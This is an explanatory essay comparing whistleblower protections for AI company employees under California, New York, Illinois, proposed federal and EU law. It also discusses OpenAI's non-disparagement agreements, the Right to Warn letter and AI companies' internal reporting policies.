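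An ethics team member who wants to criticise her company's hiring software for rejecting women would be safer if she and her colleagues published a letter saying that managers make them approve products without time to test them, and gave the software as an example. But readers would learn more about the team's deadlines than about the women the software rejects.

### What whistleblower laws add

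Whistleblower laws protect people who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law with protections specifically for staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the models that need the most computing power.

The statute, as published by FindLaw, protects "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The company can't use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

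The definitions are narrow. According to FindLaw, a covered employee is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

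LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the law's threshold, and that nobody yet knows whether "covered" employees include most safety-related staff or only a few specialists. SB 53 excludes contractors, although companies often use them to test models. But an older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of any law, including SB 53, to a government agency. For example, it would protect an engineer outside the safety team who told an agency that the company had published a misleading statement about its safety framework.

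SB 53's rules on proof are more favourable to employees. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This matters when an employer has mixed motives or an outspoken employee has also broken a rule. A court can temporarily block the dismissal, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, or 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the employee is a more realistic deterrent.

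Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections are inadequate as written but that the state could improve them through interpretation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the narrow definition of a covered employee. It says the law protects staff who "warn the public", but the statute's list of recipients includes neither the public nor outside evaluators. The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI made the omission of outside evaluators more important.

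### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own whistleblower section, which also covered contractors. The legislature removed it in amendments signed in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state's general whistleblower law still applies, which limits the loss of protection.

That law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, is in some ways broader than SB 53. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. An employee can go to a regulator, a court, or a member of Congress or a city council. They usually have to tell a supervisor first and give the employer reasonable time to fix the problem, unless the danger is imminent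 and serious. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly copies California's SB 53. Both laws require an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as going further than California's.

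A short amendment at the end of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* may prove more important. It adds a rule to the state's general Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses, in good faith, any violation of the new AI law. The Whistleblower Act's main provisions specify who must receive the information, such as a government agency or a supervisor, but the new rule does not. An employee who told a journalist that a company had ignored its own safety framework could therefore argue that the law protected the disclosure. The company would presumably reply that the legislature never meant to cover disclosures to the press, and no court has yet had the chance to decide.

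### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced in May 2025, would apply nationwide and to all kinds of AI. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

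The people an employee may report to include regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, and managers. An employee who won their case would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. Someone earning $300,000 a year who spent a year out of work would receive $600,000 in back pay, before interest and compensation. Employers couldn't use a contract to remove these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

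Twenty-two whistleblower and AI groups support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But it had not left committee by mid-2026, as wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows. Unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it became law, it would not protect an employee who went straight to the public.

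### Europe's conditions for going public

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects some public disclosures. It covers workers, contractors, shareholders, trainees, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for helping them. The person making the disclosure must reasonably believe it reveals a breach of EU law in one of the listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection or personal data. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

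Article 15, *Public Disclosures*, protects a person who goes public in either of two situations:

- They reported to an authority, with or without reporting inside the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- They had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach could be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage might be irreversible. They can also go public if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or had little prospect of success.

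An authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If a company were six weeks from releasing its hiring software, the release would come before that deadline. A researcher who published before the release would be protected only under the second set of conditions. Discrimination isn't among the listed areas, so she would also need to show a breach of something else, such as data protection law. National laws can extend the list.

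The directive's remedies depend partly on each country's law. In general, once employees show that they made a report and were then treated badly, the employer must prove that it had a legitimate reason for the treatment. A person who meets the directive's conditions can also disclose trade secrets without liability.

This protection did not automatically cover reports of AI Act violations until 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on the same day, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Employees can send the AI Office encrypted reports.

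| Law | Who it covers | Which dangers count | Whom they may tell | Main remedies | Protection for going public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, some colleagues and managers | Damages, court orders, legal fees | None stated |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees, contractors | Illegal acts and specific dangers to the public | Supervisors and public bodies, including legislators | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | None stated |
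| Illinois, from January 2027 | Safety staff under the AI law, all employees under the general law | Catastrophic risks, illegal acts and specific dangers | Officials and managers | A claim under the Whistleblower Act | Arguable, for violations of the AI law |
| Federal bill, not in force | Employees and contractors, current and former | Illegal acts, unaddressed dangers and security weaknesses | Regulators, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | None stated |
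| EU directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of listed EU laws | The company or an authority | Set partly by national law | Yes, on conditions |

### A report to an authority and a published critique

A report gives evidence to someone who may have the power to investigate. It can include confidential details, and the person making it only needs a reasonable belief that something is wrong. A published critique gives customers, other researchers and voters something to examine and dispute, and its author may not think anyone has broken a law.

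None of the American laws described here would clearly have protected the publication of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and the EU directive would have required a breach of EU law. The harms the paper described were mostly lawful consequences of an ordinary research programme, and it was written to persuade others in the field, not to start an investigation.

The hiring software raises a similar difficulty, because it could pass the disparate-impact test while rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men. The researcher may have found a real injustice and still struggle to show reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law.

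US trade secret law likewise gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity does not cover publishing the same secret in a paper.

### Promises not to criticise

Contracts can stop people from criticising a company long after they leave it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that the agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One departing employee, Kokotajlo, refused and believed he was giving up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

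Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that the provision embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI powers over former employees' shares. He may not have read them closely, but he was responsible for them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. The promise still applied where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

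Public embarrassment probably solved this faster than a lawsuit would have. But the agreements had worked until then, because people who had signed them couldn't easily warn others.

The "Right to Warn" letter followed on 4 June, with 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of AI's risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

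- Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
- To create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- To let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

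The last commitment is the most demanding. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would decide too quickly that other methods had failed, and publish something useful to a criminal. The signatories partly addressed this worry by accepting that staff should avoid unnecessary disclosures and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, use it first. The EU directive follows a similar sequence, which suggests the idea is workable, although the directive applies only to breaches of law.

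SB 53 and the Illinois law have since made some of the letter's requests compulsory for frontier developers. They require a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company, and they forbid contracts that block protected reports to officials. They don't forbid every promise not to criticise the company in public.

### What company policies offer

OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy later in 2024. It tells staff how to report problems internally, including anonymously, and recognises their right to go to government agencies. Anthropic went further on public criticism in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages its models' risks. The company promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause existed. At Google DeepMind, only the newer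 contracts omit the lifetime ban on criticism.

These policies are useful because employees can quote them to a manager and journalists can quote them to the company. Anthropic's promise not to enforce a contract is especially valuable to someone who has left. It helps a current employee less, because it doesn't guarantee that they will keep their job. A company that sincerely forbids retaliation can also still decide that a particular disclosure breached confidentiality.

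A better policy would specify which subjects staff can discuss publicly without approval, how long a review can take, and who hears an appeal. It would also require the company to give researchers written reasons for refusing permission to publish.

### Would better law let critics do their job?

Gebru has argued that people can't do AI ethics work inside companies without strong labour and whistleblower protections. There is a good case for these protections even if few people ever sue, because managers behave differently when their lawyers warn that a dismissal will be expensive. An employee who knows she can report a danger and keep the shares she has earned may also report it earlier, when the company can still fix it.

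Legal protection mostly helps employees after a dismissal, although under SB 53 a court can stop a dismissal while the case continues. It can't give a team influence or a budget. No whistleblower law would have given OpenAI's Superalignment team the computing power it was promised, or made Microsoft block artists' names in its image generator. A company can obey every rule against retaliation and still leave a researcher out of launch meetings, deny her data, or close her team in a general reorganisation, and she would struggle to prove that any of these was a punishment.

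Better laws would probably help people most when they find a serious danger, have evidence of it, and know an authority able to act. The strongest improvements would be to protect contractors and evaluators, lower SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties, and add a right to go public when an authority fails to respond. A researcher with a critical paper about a lawful product instead needs a contract that lets her publish after a fixed review period. Few employers will offer that unless she negotiates for it before taking the job.
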